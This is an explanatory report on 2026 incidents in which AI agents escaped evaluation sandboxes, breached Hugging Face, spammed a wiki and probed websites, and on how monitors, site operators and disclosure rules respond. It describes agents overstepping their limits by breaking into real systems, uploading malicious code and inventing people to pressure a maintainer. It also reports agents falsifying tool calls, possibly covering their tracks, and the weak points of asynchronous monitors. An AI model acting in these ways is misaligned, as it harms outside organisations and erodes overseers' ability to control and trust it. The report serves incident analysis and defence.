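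OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and evaluation runs. It claims that the new system would have detected the initial activity in July and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

A monitor could plausibly have raised a flag in time. The agents regained internet access more than three days before they first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face, and in that time they built the message board and broke out of their sandboxes. Their reasoning was often explicit, so a monitor that read it would have had many chances to flag them.

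But OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, about the case that had prompted it to expand the system. It acknowledges that hindsight helped it find this kind of behaviour when it later reviewed old runs. It gives no false-positive rate for the monitor. The July evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents, so if the monitor wrongly flagged even 1% of them, the security team would have received hundreds of false alarms. A better test would run the monitor on incidents that OpenAI had not studied when it designed the monitor, and on ordinary runs of the same evaluations.

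OpenAI makes two similar claims about the safeguards it uses for customers. It says its cybersecurity classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk output in ExploitGym as unsafe. This is weak evidence because the task is to write attacks, and a classifier that flags attacks would also flag agents that followed the rules. OpenAI also says that in preliminary tests on runs from the incident, auto-review, the automated check on agents' actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is more relevant because auto-review judges individual actions, but OpenAI doesn't say how many permitted actions it would also have flagged.

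Paging responders would not necessarily have stopped the evaluation either. On June 27, they knew about the message board and the misuse of the package server, but the evaluation continued. They might have learned much the same thing from a page on July 9 or 10. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Its claim about July depends on that rule at least as much as on the monitor.

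### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 logs, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board. To check how complete the logs were, they looked in them for the actions that had written 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that the logs covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from July 7 to 13. The estimates of how many agents took part are therefore fairly reliable.

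The investigators' account of why the agents acted is less certain. Many of the logs ran to millions of tokens, which they say people could not have read in the time available, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. They found that it made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and may have made the agents look more impressive than they were. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one investigator half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation". GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

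The investigators found that agents had falsified tool calls in about 7% of the logs, apparently always as small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two statements may refer to different copies of the logs, but neither report explains the difference.

OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the period covered, June 26 to July 13, which left out the training runs in May and the attack on its own systems on July 19. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment, say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text. They could not run the research model that carried out most of the attack. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including how training produced the behaviour, could take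 weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### How long two other discoveries took

That month, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in their own cybersecurity tests.

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack on an outsider in the incident | July 9 | July 25 | April |
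| Discovery | July 20 | July 28 | July 24 |
| Delay | 11 days | 3 days | 12 to 16 weeks |
| What led to it | An alert about OpenAI's own systems, then a match with Hugging Face's findings | An alert about outbound traffic | A search of old logs after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Stopping the tests | Began 5.5 hours after the alert | Within an hour of the alert | On the first day of the search |

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

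On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team received an alert about data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's log within minutes, found the malicious code and stopped every run. OpenAI's responders had also traced their alert of June 27 to a particular evaluation, but they let the evaluation continue. The decision was easier for AISI's staff because they saw an attack on outsiders and had only 122 runs to stop.

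AISI was also lucky that the agent used Tor, because the attack might otherwise have continued for longer. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so ordinary connections to public websites would not have seemed strange. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI acknowledges that it had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran.

AISI's results also suggest that unsolvable tasks explain only part of this behaviour. In several runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to complete within its intended limits. But some agents exceeded those limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Fixing impossible tasks would probably reduce the behaviour but not eliminate it.

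In Anthropic's case, no alert went off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its old logs on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its breach. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left a connection open.

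The victims gave no warning either. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems. Anthropic still learned of the attack only from its own search.

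Anthropic says real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Four of the six runs, all by Claude Opus 4.7, support this. In each, the model noted in its written reasoning that the system it had broken into was real, then carried on.

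## How can a website tell that it is being abused by an agent?

Two organisations didn't notice that Anthropic's agents had broken into their systems until Anthropic told them. A website has far less evidence than the agent's developer. It can record the requests it receives, their timing, the accounts and network addresses they come from, and any edits. It has no record of the user's instructions, the agent's reasoning, or what the agent does on other sites.

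### What the site's log contains

In the invented accident-data run described earlier, an agent used someone else's access key to get a table that the transport ministry had refused it. The ministry's own log of the visit might look like this, where 200 means success and 403 means refusal:

```
10:04:02  open portal                              200
10:04:09  download tables for 2020 to 2024         200
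10:04:15  request table for 2025                   403
10:04:21  open public downloads page               200
10:05:10  request table for 2025 with key K-4471   200
```

Only five of the agent's twelve actions reached the ministry. Its staff can't see that the journalist had told the agent to leave non-public figures blank, or that the agent found the key in a public script. But unlike the monitors who read the agent's log, they know whose key it is, and they can ask its owner who made the request.

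A site owner has to work out whether a visitor is automated, whose agent it is, and whether it is doing harm. In this log, the pace is weak evidence of automation, nothing identifies the agent's operator, and the key is strong evidence of abuse. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 exclusively for AI agents, was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day by the end of that month, all from agents, as its owner intended. DSEwiki's moderator didn't want any of the posts it received, though there were far fewer of them.

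### Signs of automation

Traffic volume is the simplest clue, and it works best on quiet sites. DSEwiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In the week from June 16, agents made about 13,000, or 77 an hour. An alarm set at ten edits a day would have gone off that week at the latest, and probably would not have gone off in the decade before. A few hundred extra requests a day, as at UNCTAD's data portal, could easily go unnoticed on a busy site.

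The order of requests can be more informative than their number. According to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*, the AI oversight lab Transluce found agents that began probing sites for weaknesses after their ordinary requests failed. They sent seven such probes to the University of New Mexico's digital library and twelve to Data USA, a statistics site, but Transluce found no evidence that any succeeded. A site can search its log for this sequence, but the sequence is better evidence of harm than of an agent, because a person with a script could produce it too.

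A browser fingerprint combines details that a visiting program reveals, such as its version, screen size, fonts and way of opening an encrypted connection. If a program claims to be Chrome but connects in a way that Chrome never does, the claim is probably false. An agent that operates a real browser has a real browser's fingerprint, so some sites also examine behaviour such as pointer movements, scrolling and the pauses between keystrokes. Both methods look for departures from what is typical, so they may mistake people who use screen readers, keyboard navigation or privacy tools for software. The name a program gives for itself is even weaker evidence, because many AI chatbots fetch pages under the name of an ordinary browser.

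A decoy page or link is one that a human visitor has no reason to open, such as a link hidden by the page's design. A program that reads the page's code may follow the link and reveal that it is automated, but a harmless search crawler may do the same. The use of a decoy password or key is better evidence of abuse. If the ministry had planted the key in the public script and issued it to nobody, it could have told immediately from the last line of the log that the visitor had no permission.

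A site can also show each visitor a different invented phrase and later check which phrases appear in a chatbot's answers. A match links the chatbot to the program that collected the page. However, chatbots sometimes repeat text that a site showed only to a search engine's crawler, so the company that collected a page may not be the one whose chatbot used it.

Even an accurate detector of automation is a poor detector of abuse. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of agents and mistakes 1% of people for agents. In this invented example, a site receives 100,000 visits in a day:

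| Visitor | Visits | Flagged as automated |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98,000 | 980 |
| Legitimate agents | 1,980 | 1,881 |
| Abusive agents | 20 | 19 |

About two-thirds of the 2,880 flagged visits really are automated, but only one in 152 is abusive.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack

Hugging Face had much better evidence than most victims. Its software searched security records for anomalies and used a language model to sort them. A combination of signals revealed the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system. The attacker carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, using what appeared to be a framework for security research. But the company didn't know which model was involved, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed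 or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours and would usually have taken days.

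A fuller technical timeline followed in late July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 clusters. Much of this detail came from the agents' own logs, some of which Hugging Face's staff recovered, while shutting the attackers out, from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. The staff matched the commands in those logs to Hugging Face's server records, which are the only evidence most websites would have.

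The 17,600 actions include some that took place before the agents got into Hugging Face's infrastructure. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside for only about two and a half, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Most actions also failed, according to Fortune (2026), and the agents made every destructive call to the cloud service as a dry run, which simulates a command without carrying it out. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests, though they also took internal data and credentials.

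Hugging Face had some of the agents' logs but could not fully establish who had acted or why. Its timeline describes one agent trying to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had OpenAI's records, instead found hundreds of agents, many of which were apparently looking for information about the scoring.

OpenAI publicly acknowledged responsibility on July 21 (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*), so the attribution is secure.

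A site can catch an attacker without knowing that it is an agent. Elastic says its existing detection rules look for the kinds of behaviour seen at each stage of this attack. Elastic sells those rules and made the comparison after the event, so this is weaker evidence than a test on live traffic. Elastic's claim is still plausible, because an agent that steals cloud credentials and moves between machines leaves many of the same traces as a person who does so.

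### Who was posting on DSEwiki?

The researchers who found the DSEwiki posts had no access to the company's systems. After the Hugging Face breach, a team led by the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, searched the internet for other agents. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, they asked a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website an agent with restricted web access might be able to write to, and its suggestions included old wikis. The team used DSEwiki's edit history to rebuild pages that the moderator had deleted. They found about 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names.

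There was strong evidence that the posts were automated. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the posts appeared at superhuman speed and focused on technical questions typical of AI evaluations. The writers also called themselves and one another agents.

Working out whose agents they were took several clues, including one from eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) about OpenAI's page-fetching service. Most of the clues have another possible explanation:

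| Clue | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| About half the names suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" | Anyone can choose such a name |
| About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure addresses | Azure rents computers to many customers |
| Related traffic came from ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's page-fetching service | The service also fetches pages for ordinary ChatGPT users |
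| Visitors on OpenAI's own network began reading the site on June 21 | Staff could have been investigating somebody else's agents |

The visits are the hardest clue to explain any other way. They began more than two months before the researchers published, and the editing stopped the day after publication, apart from a brief burst in early July. Together, the clues made OpenAI by far the most likely source, although TechSpot noted that nobody had independently confirmed it. OpenAI then acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" but disputed that the tampering amounted to attempted hacking.

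Outsiders could read the posts but had to guess the agents' instructions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) said the activity was probably a test of hacking ability, while Willison thought it was a web research benchmark. Willison's explanation fits better because the agents were exchanging answers and links for timed lookup tasks.

The moderator could recognise the harm without knowing any of this. According to Business Today (2026), deleting the pages one by one took the moderator part of every evening for six weeks, or tens of hours in total.

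Attribution is much weaker for the sites people found afterwards. Volunteers on the Swarmchasers Discord server found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most of these finds consist of a few posts and that many lack independent confirmation. Most of the newly found sites had no link to a particular company, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki at that point.

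### Public traces of visits to 55 websites

*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 48-hour investigation by Asymmetric Security that used only public data, without the affected sites' internal logs or the agents' logs. Agents had reached some sites through outside services that open links for a visitor and publish a record of what happened. Those records, and copies of requests in a public web archive, preserved part of the agents' activity.

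The data requested provided one link to OpenAI. On June 21, an agent on DSEwiki asked for prescription statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW). The public records show requests for the same kind of AIHW data, which were made on June 20 and 21 according to Transluce. This is good evidence that the AIHW requests came from the same group of agents, but it doesn't establish who visited all the other sites. Smalley reports that the company gave little detail about how it reached its conclusions and that no outside expert had confirmed them.

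Smalley's report says agents accessed data from all 55 sites, but Majid and colleagues distinguish attempts from successes and describe the activity at several of the best-known sites, including the Mayo Clinic, as probing. Agents looked for exposed files on Climate Reanalyzer, a climate data site, and tried to make a US Department of Education database return extra records, but the investigators found no evidence that either attempt worked. Agents did get data from AIHW's pre-production system, a version of the site meant for testing. As far as the investigators know, all of that data was already public.

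Some records had been erased or were inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out access to sensitive data, even though they had no evidence of it. Pippa Thompson, a co-founder of Asymmetric, told the Financial Times that the agents may have covered their tracks deliberately. The company could not establish whether they had, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government websites*.

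OpenAI told the newspaper that it was reviewing misaligned activity and that most of what Asymmetric had found involved "routine research tasks". In saying this, OpenAI played down the findings more than it disputed who ran the agents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission said that nobody had accessed private information on its site.

Outsiders don't have access to some of the better evidence. Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, a Romanian account of the Financial Times report, quotes Zainab Ali Majid, another co-founder, as saying that OpenAI holds the agents' reasoning logs and the affected sites hold some records. The logs could show what the agents had been asked to do, and the sites' records could show what data left their servers.

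### Signed identities for agents

All this detective work would be easier if agents identified themselves in a way that others could not fake. Web Bot Auth is a scheme for doing this with digital signatures:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at an address that websites can look up.
2. When the agent sends a request, the operator's software uses the private key to sign parts of it, such as the name of the destination site and the period for which the signature is valid.
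3. The site looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed the request for that site.

A signature is much stronger evidence than a username or a block of Azure addresses. If OpenAI's agents had signed their requests, DSEwiki's moderator could have known whom to contact when the posts first attracted attention on June 2, three months before OpenAI's role became public. A signature would help less when an agent goes through an outside service, because the site then receives the request from that service.

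A signature identifies an operator but doesn't show that the agent is behaving well. If the agents on DSEwiki had signed every request, the moderator would still have had about 17,000 unwanted posts to delete. A hijacked agent would still sign its requests, and so would an agent run by someone with a stolen API key. The signature also may not identify the user, so the site still needs the operator's help to find the right run in the operator's logs.

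A missing signature isn't evidence of abuse either, because people's browsers and many ordinary programs don't normally sign requests this way. Identity is most useful alongside a record of behavior, because a site can then restrict one operator's agents without blocking everyone else's.

### What blocking all automation would cost

Instead of making these distinctions, a site's operator could try to block every automated visitor. In the invented example above, that would stop 19 abusive visits but also turn away 1,881 legitimate agents and 980 people. Some of those agents would be comparing prices for a customer or filling in a form for someone who struggles to use the website. Blocking is likely to turn away more legitimate visitors as more people use agents. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the growth of agent traffic at nearly 8,000%, although a percentage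 that large usually means the starting point was low.

Search engines and web archives also depend on automated visits. Asymmetric's investigation relied partly on archived copies, so blocking all bots would remove some of the evidence that outsiders use to find abuse.

Blocking may not keep a persistent agent out either. At AIHW, the agents ran into anti-bot measures on the main website, moved to the pre-production server and downloaded a public file there, according to Mint. A better-behaved agent would have stopped at the block, leaving its user without the file. An official bulk download would have given that user the file, and might have given the other agents less reason to look elsewhere.

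Restricting particular actions is usually less burdensome than banning automation. DSEwiki could have left its pages open to every reader and held edits from new contributors until the moderator approved them. The wiki had previously received about two edits a year, so this would have taken almost no work. A wiki with hundreds of genuine contributors a day would need more moderators or have to limit how often each new account can post.

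## What happens after an agent is flagged?

Website administrators who notice an abusive agent can refuse its requests or undo its edits. The agent's operator and the model provider can interrupt the run, read its log and warn anyone it may have harmed. They usually have to act before they know whether the flag is right, so the response depends on how much damage the agent could do in the meantime and how much harm a wrongful interruption would cause.

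### From a note in the log to a shutdown

| Response | Effect on the agent | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Log the flag only | None | Weak signs of any kind of abuse |
| Alert someone | None until that person acts | Misuse, if the alert goes to someone other than the user |
| Ask the user | Waits for an answer | Overreach, and hijacking if the user can see what the agent is about to do |
| Block the action | Loses one action but continues | A single forbidden step, usually overreach |
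| Stop the run | Ends | Hijacking, misuse and repeated overreach |
| Shut down a class of runs | Ends, along with similar agents | Overreach that other runs are likely to repeat |

A single unexplained login is a poor reason to interrupt someone's work, but it can be logged. Reviewers can then find patterns worth investigating, such as the same login in 40 runs on one account, though logging doesn't prevent harm in the meantime.

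An alert leaves the agent running until someone responds. According to AiNews, the monitor on OpenAI's coding agents flags misaligned behaviour within 30 minutes, and OpenAI plans to move towards blocking high-risk actions before they happen. Who should receive the alert depends on the suspected cause. A user will want to know if their agent overreached, but if the user is suspected of misusing the agent, the alert should go to the employer's security team or the provider's reviewers, so that it doesn't warn the user.

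Asking the user to approve an action works well when the user doesn't want it. In the invented accident-data run, the journalist had told the agent to leave non-public figures blank, and would probably refuse to let it use a stranger's access key. But approval would not make the action legitimate, because the journalist can't give permission on behalf of the key's owner or the ministry. After a hijacking, the approval request should show the exact action and where the instruction came from, since the agent's description may be misleading.

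An agent whose action is blocked still has the same goal and may look for another route. If it was hijacked, the planted text is also still in its conversation. Stopping the run and starting again without that text is safer, and the operator should replace any password or key the agent may have exposed. A user who is misusing the agent can start another run, so someone also has to deal with the user's account.

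Shutting down a class of runs makes sense when the fault is in the model or the task. OpenAI paused access to its long-running internal model after it misbehaved, and later restored limited access with closer monitoring and more control for users. The company went further with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. That model was "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from further research access, according to Quartz (2026). For hijacking, a narrower measure may be enough, such as blocking all of an operator's agents from opening the page that contains the planted text.

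### When OpenAI flags a customer's agent

OpenAI's misalignment monitoring for customers who use Astra combines several of these responses. It checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions correctly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes, which is mainly a test for overreach and hijacking. An agent that steals data because its user told it to has interpreted its instructions correctly, so catching misuse depends more on OpenAI's other checks.

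A customer's software can reach the model through two interfaces, the Responses API and the older Chat Completions API. OpenAI gives them different coverage:

| Type of request | What the monitoring system can do |
|---|---|
| Responses API, with a mechanism that preserves the conversation | Stop the conversation and send an alert |
| Responses API, without such a mechanism | Send an alert only |
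| Chat Completions API | Nothing, though other safety checks still apply |

The mechanisms in the first row are reasoning that persists between requests, a connection that stays open (a WebSocket), and OpenAI's method of condensing long conversations. They let the system recognise and refuse a new request that continues a flagged conversation. Customers receive alerts only if they have set up an address for them, and setting one up does not turn on automatic stopping. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* mentions monitoring only for the first row, so a customer in the second row would be unwise to rely on alerts alone.

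The monitor works asynchronously, which means that it reviews the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent continues. Suppose an accounting firm asks an agent to copy its client files to a new storage system. The firm's records might look like this invented example:

```
14:00:05  copy folder clients-2019            done
14:00:31  delete folder clients-2019          done
14:00:40  OpenAI's monitor flags the conversation
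14:00:41  next request to the model           403 misalignment_policy_violation
14:00:42  delete folder clients-2020          done
```

The flag came nine seconds after the first deletion. OpenAI refused the next request, but the second deletion still happened because the model had already issued the command and the customer's software had queued it. Although OpenAI can withhold the model's next step, it can't recall a command that the customer's software has already received.

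OpenAI therefore asks the customer to take three steps:

1. Stop carrying out actions from the affected conversation, and do not retry the task automatically.
2. Preserve the identifiers of the requests and responses, the tool calls and the application's own records.
3. Show the error to the person responsible for the task, who should check the agent's actions and any changes it has made.

The ban on automatic retries matters because software often repeats a failed request by default, and here a new run might resume deleting folders. The accounting firm should also check that the new storage system holds a complete copy of both folders, and use a backup to restore anything missing.

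An OpenAI alert initially contains only an identifier. The customer's software uses it to fetch the details, including a general category of concern and which request and response to look up. If the `request_paused` field is "true", OpenAI has registered a block, but the agent may still be running. OpenAI warns that its alerts aren't a complete history, so the customer needs to keep its own log.

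When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI advises users to leave it stopped if they can't tell whether continuing is appropriate. If they do continue, the monitor stays on and may pause the task again. On mobile devices, OpenAI may end the conversation without a detailed explanation or a way to resume it. A company can have alerts about its employees' use sent to a central address, which is useful if an employee is misusing the agent.

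### What the flag leaves open

OpenAI says a flag doesn't establish that the user broke its rules or that the agent acted against its instructions. The deletions at the accounting firm have at least four possible explanations. The firm's procedures may call for deleting old copies after a move, in which case the agent did nothing wrong. The agent may have decided on its own that tidying up was part of the job. A client's document may have contained planted text telling the agent to delete the folder. Or an employee may have wanted to destroy records and used the move to hide it.

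A reviewer can start with the request and the firm's procedures, then read everything the agent opened before the first deletion, since any planted text would probably be there. If the employee's request was innocently worded, the reviewer may not be able to tell the fourth explanation from the first using the log, and the firm would need evidence from outside the run. It would be unfair to discipline the employee based on the flag alone or to assume that the agent was at fault.

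### Privacy and missing records

A monitor has to read an agent's work to check it, and that work may include medical notes, legal advice or unreleased code. Some business customers therefore arrange zero data retention, under which the provider discards their data immediately after processing it.

In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to monitor such customers without keeping their data. CX Today quotes OpenAI as saying it doesn't retain prompts or replies after processing and its staff can't review them. Enterprise DNA says the system sends OpenAI only a "narrowly defined safety signal". These accounts describe the system's design and don't measure how much abuse it catches.

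This protects customers' privacy, but it leaves OpenAI with little to investigate. It can't reread the run to check whether the flag was correct, search it again with a better monitor, or tell an outside victim exactly what the agent did. The alert may not include a reason, and the user can't resume the conversation.

Under zero retention, the customer holds most of the evidence. If an agent overreached or was hijacked, the customer has good reason to investigate, because its own data may be at risk. If the agent was misused, the customer may be the culprit and can delete the log, so zero retention hampers investigations of misuse most. A customer acting in good faith can reduce the problem by keeping its own logs for a limited period and restricting who may read them.

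### OpenAI's rules for its own agents

OpenAI can impose stricter rules on its own training and test runs, where it is the operator and has the full logs. In its August report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

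If both steps took the full 30 minutes, an agent could continue for an hour after the monitor detected it. That is much faster than on July 19, when responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation. But the hour doesn't include any time the agent misbehaved before it was detected.

The rule also makes doubt a reason to pause a run. In late June, on-call staff let an evaluation continue despite worrying signs. Pausing when in doubt will interrupt some legitimate runs, because it is hard to prove that an action was permitted when nobody recorded the permission. These interruptions are easier to accept in research than in a customer's business, since a developer can usually resume training from a saved copy of the model.

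A pause also has to reach every agent involved, so OpenAI is building tools that can halt runs by workload, type of agent or evaluation task. It is also working on ending evaluations automatically if the people paged don't respond. The company says it will specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart.

Responders should save the evidence before they clean up. When OpenAI took its compromised package server offline on July 5, it preserved the server's storage. Wiping the server would have removed the agents' programs, but it would also have destroyed the record of what they had done.

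### Searching old logs and telling the victims

Investigators can use what they learn from one incident to look for misconduct in earlier runs that nobody flagged. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records for past misconduct by its agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the search uses roughly 7,000 Nvidia processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. AI systems select possible cases, and human investigators review the evidence. OpenAI has said the review could take months, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). Thirty days at that rate would cost more than $15 million, which few other operators could afford.

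By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, and it expected to notify more. A notice doesn't necessarily mean there was a break-in, because OpenAI also sends one when it can't tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public. This is sensible, because the organisation is in a better position to know.

OpenAI sends the notices as it finds cases, without waiting for the review to finish, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Sometimes people other than the affected website's owner also need to be told. In the Hugging Face incident, agents also used exposed credentials belonging to other people, who then needed to replace them.

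Late notices are less useful because many sites delete their access logs after a few weeks or months, and the victim may then be unable to check the developer's version of events. An OpenAI agent got around restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June, but the authorities heard about it only in September. A notice should give the exact times, the network addresses and any accounts the agent used, so that the recipient can search whatever records remain.

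In November, California's attorney general said OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more incidents than the company had disclosed publicly. The figure is consistent with the 100 notices, because one incident can affect several organisations and some notices are precautionary. The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about these incidents, so outsiders can't tell how serious most of them were.

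### Telling the public

OpenAI used to treat misalignment largely as a research question and describe it in research publications, according to a company statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. After criticism over the wiki posts, OpenAI promised disclosure rules, and on September 16 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six cases.

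Under the framework, any employee can flag an incident, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the target times:

| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a large investigation | No fixed time |

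These targets would be a clear improvement for smaller cases. In April 2026, for example, one of a group of OpenAI's agents put files on the public internet to share them with the others, and the company didn't publish the case until five months later. But the large-investigation track, which covers the most serious cases, has no deadline. The Hugging Face breach would have gone into that track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that breach a day after linking it to its agents, which the track would allow but not require.

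OpenAI also cautions against using the reports to estimate how often its models misbehave. The reports cover cases the company noticed and chose to publish, and their number could rise simply because its monitors improved.

Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The newspaper quotes OpenAI as saying that no industry-wide framework sets explicit standards for such disclosures. OpenAI says it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

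### Disclosure and the law

The framework is voluntary, and California has sued OpenAI partly because it considers the company's answers inadequate. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and endangering people by testing dangerous models without proper oversight. The state had subpoenaed OpenAI in September. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

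No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that it has worked constructively with the state and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. The two sides also disagree about what happened in July. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's August report says its own staff made the link and informed Hugging Face.

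The lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which are general laws that set no deadline for reporting an agent's misconduct. Other laws may require a report, for example when an agent takes personal data. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* says some US legislators have proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. Such audits could find weak safeguards before an incident, whereas a duty to report applies only after someone has noticed one.
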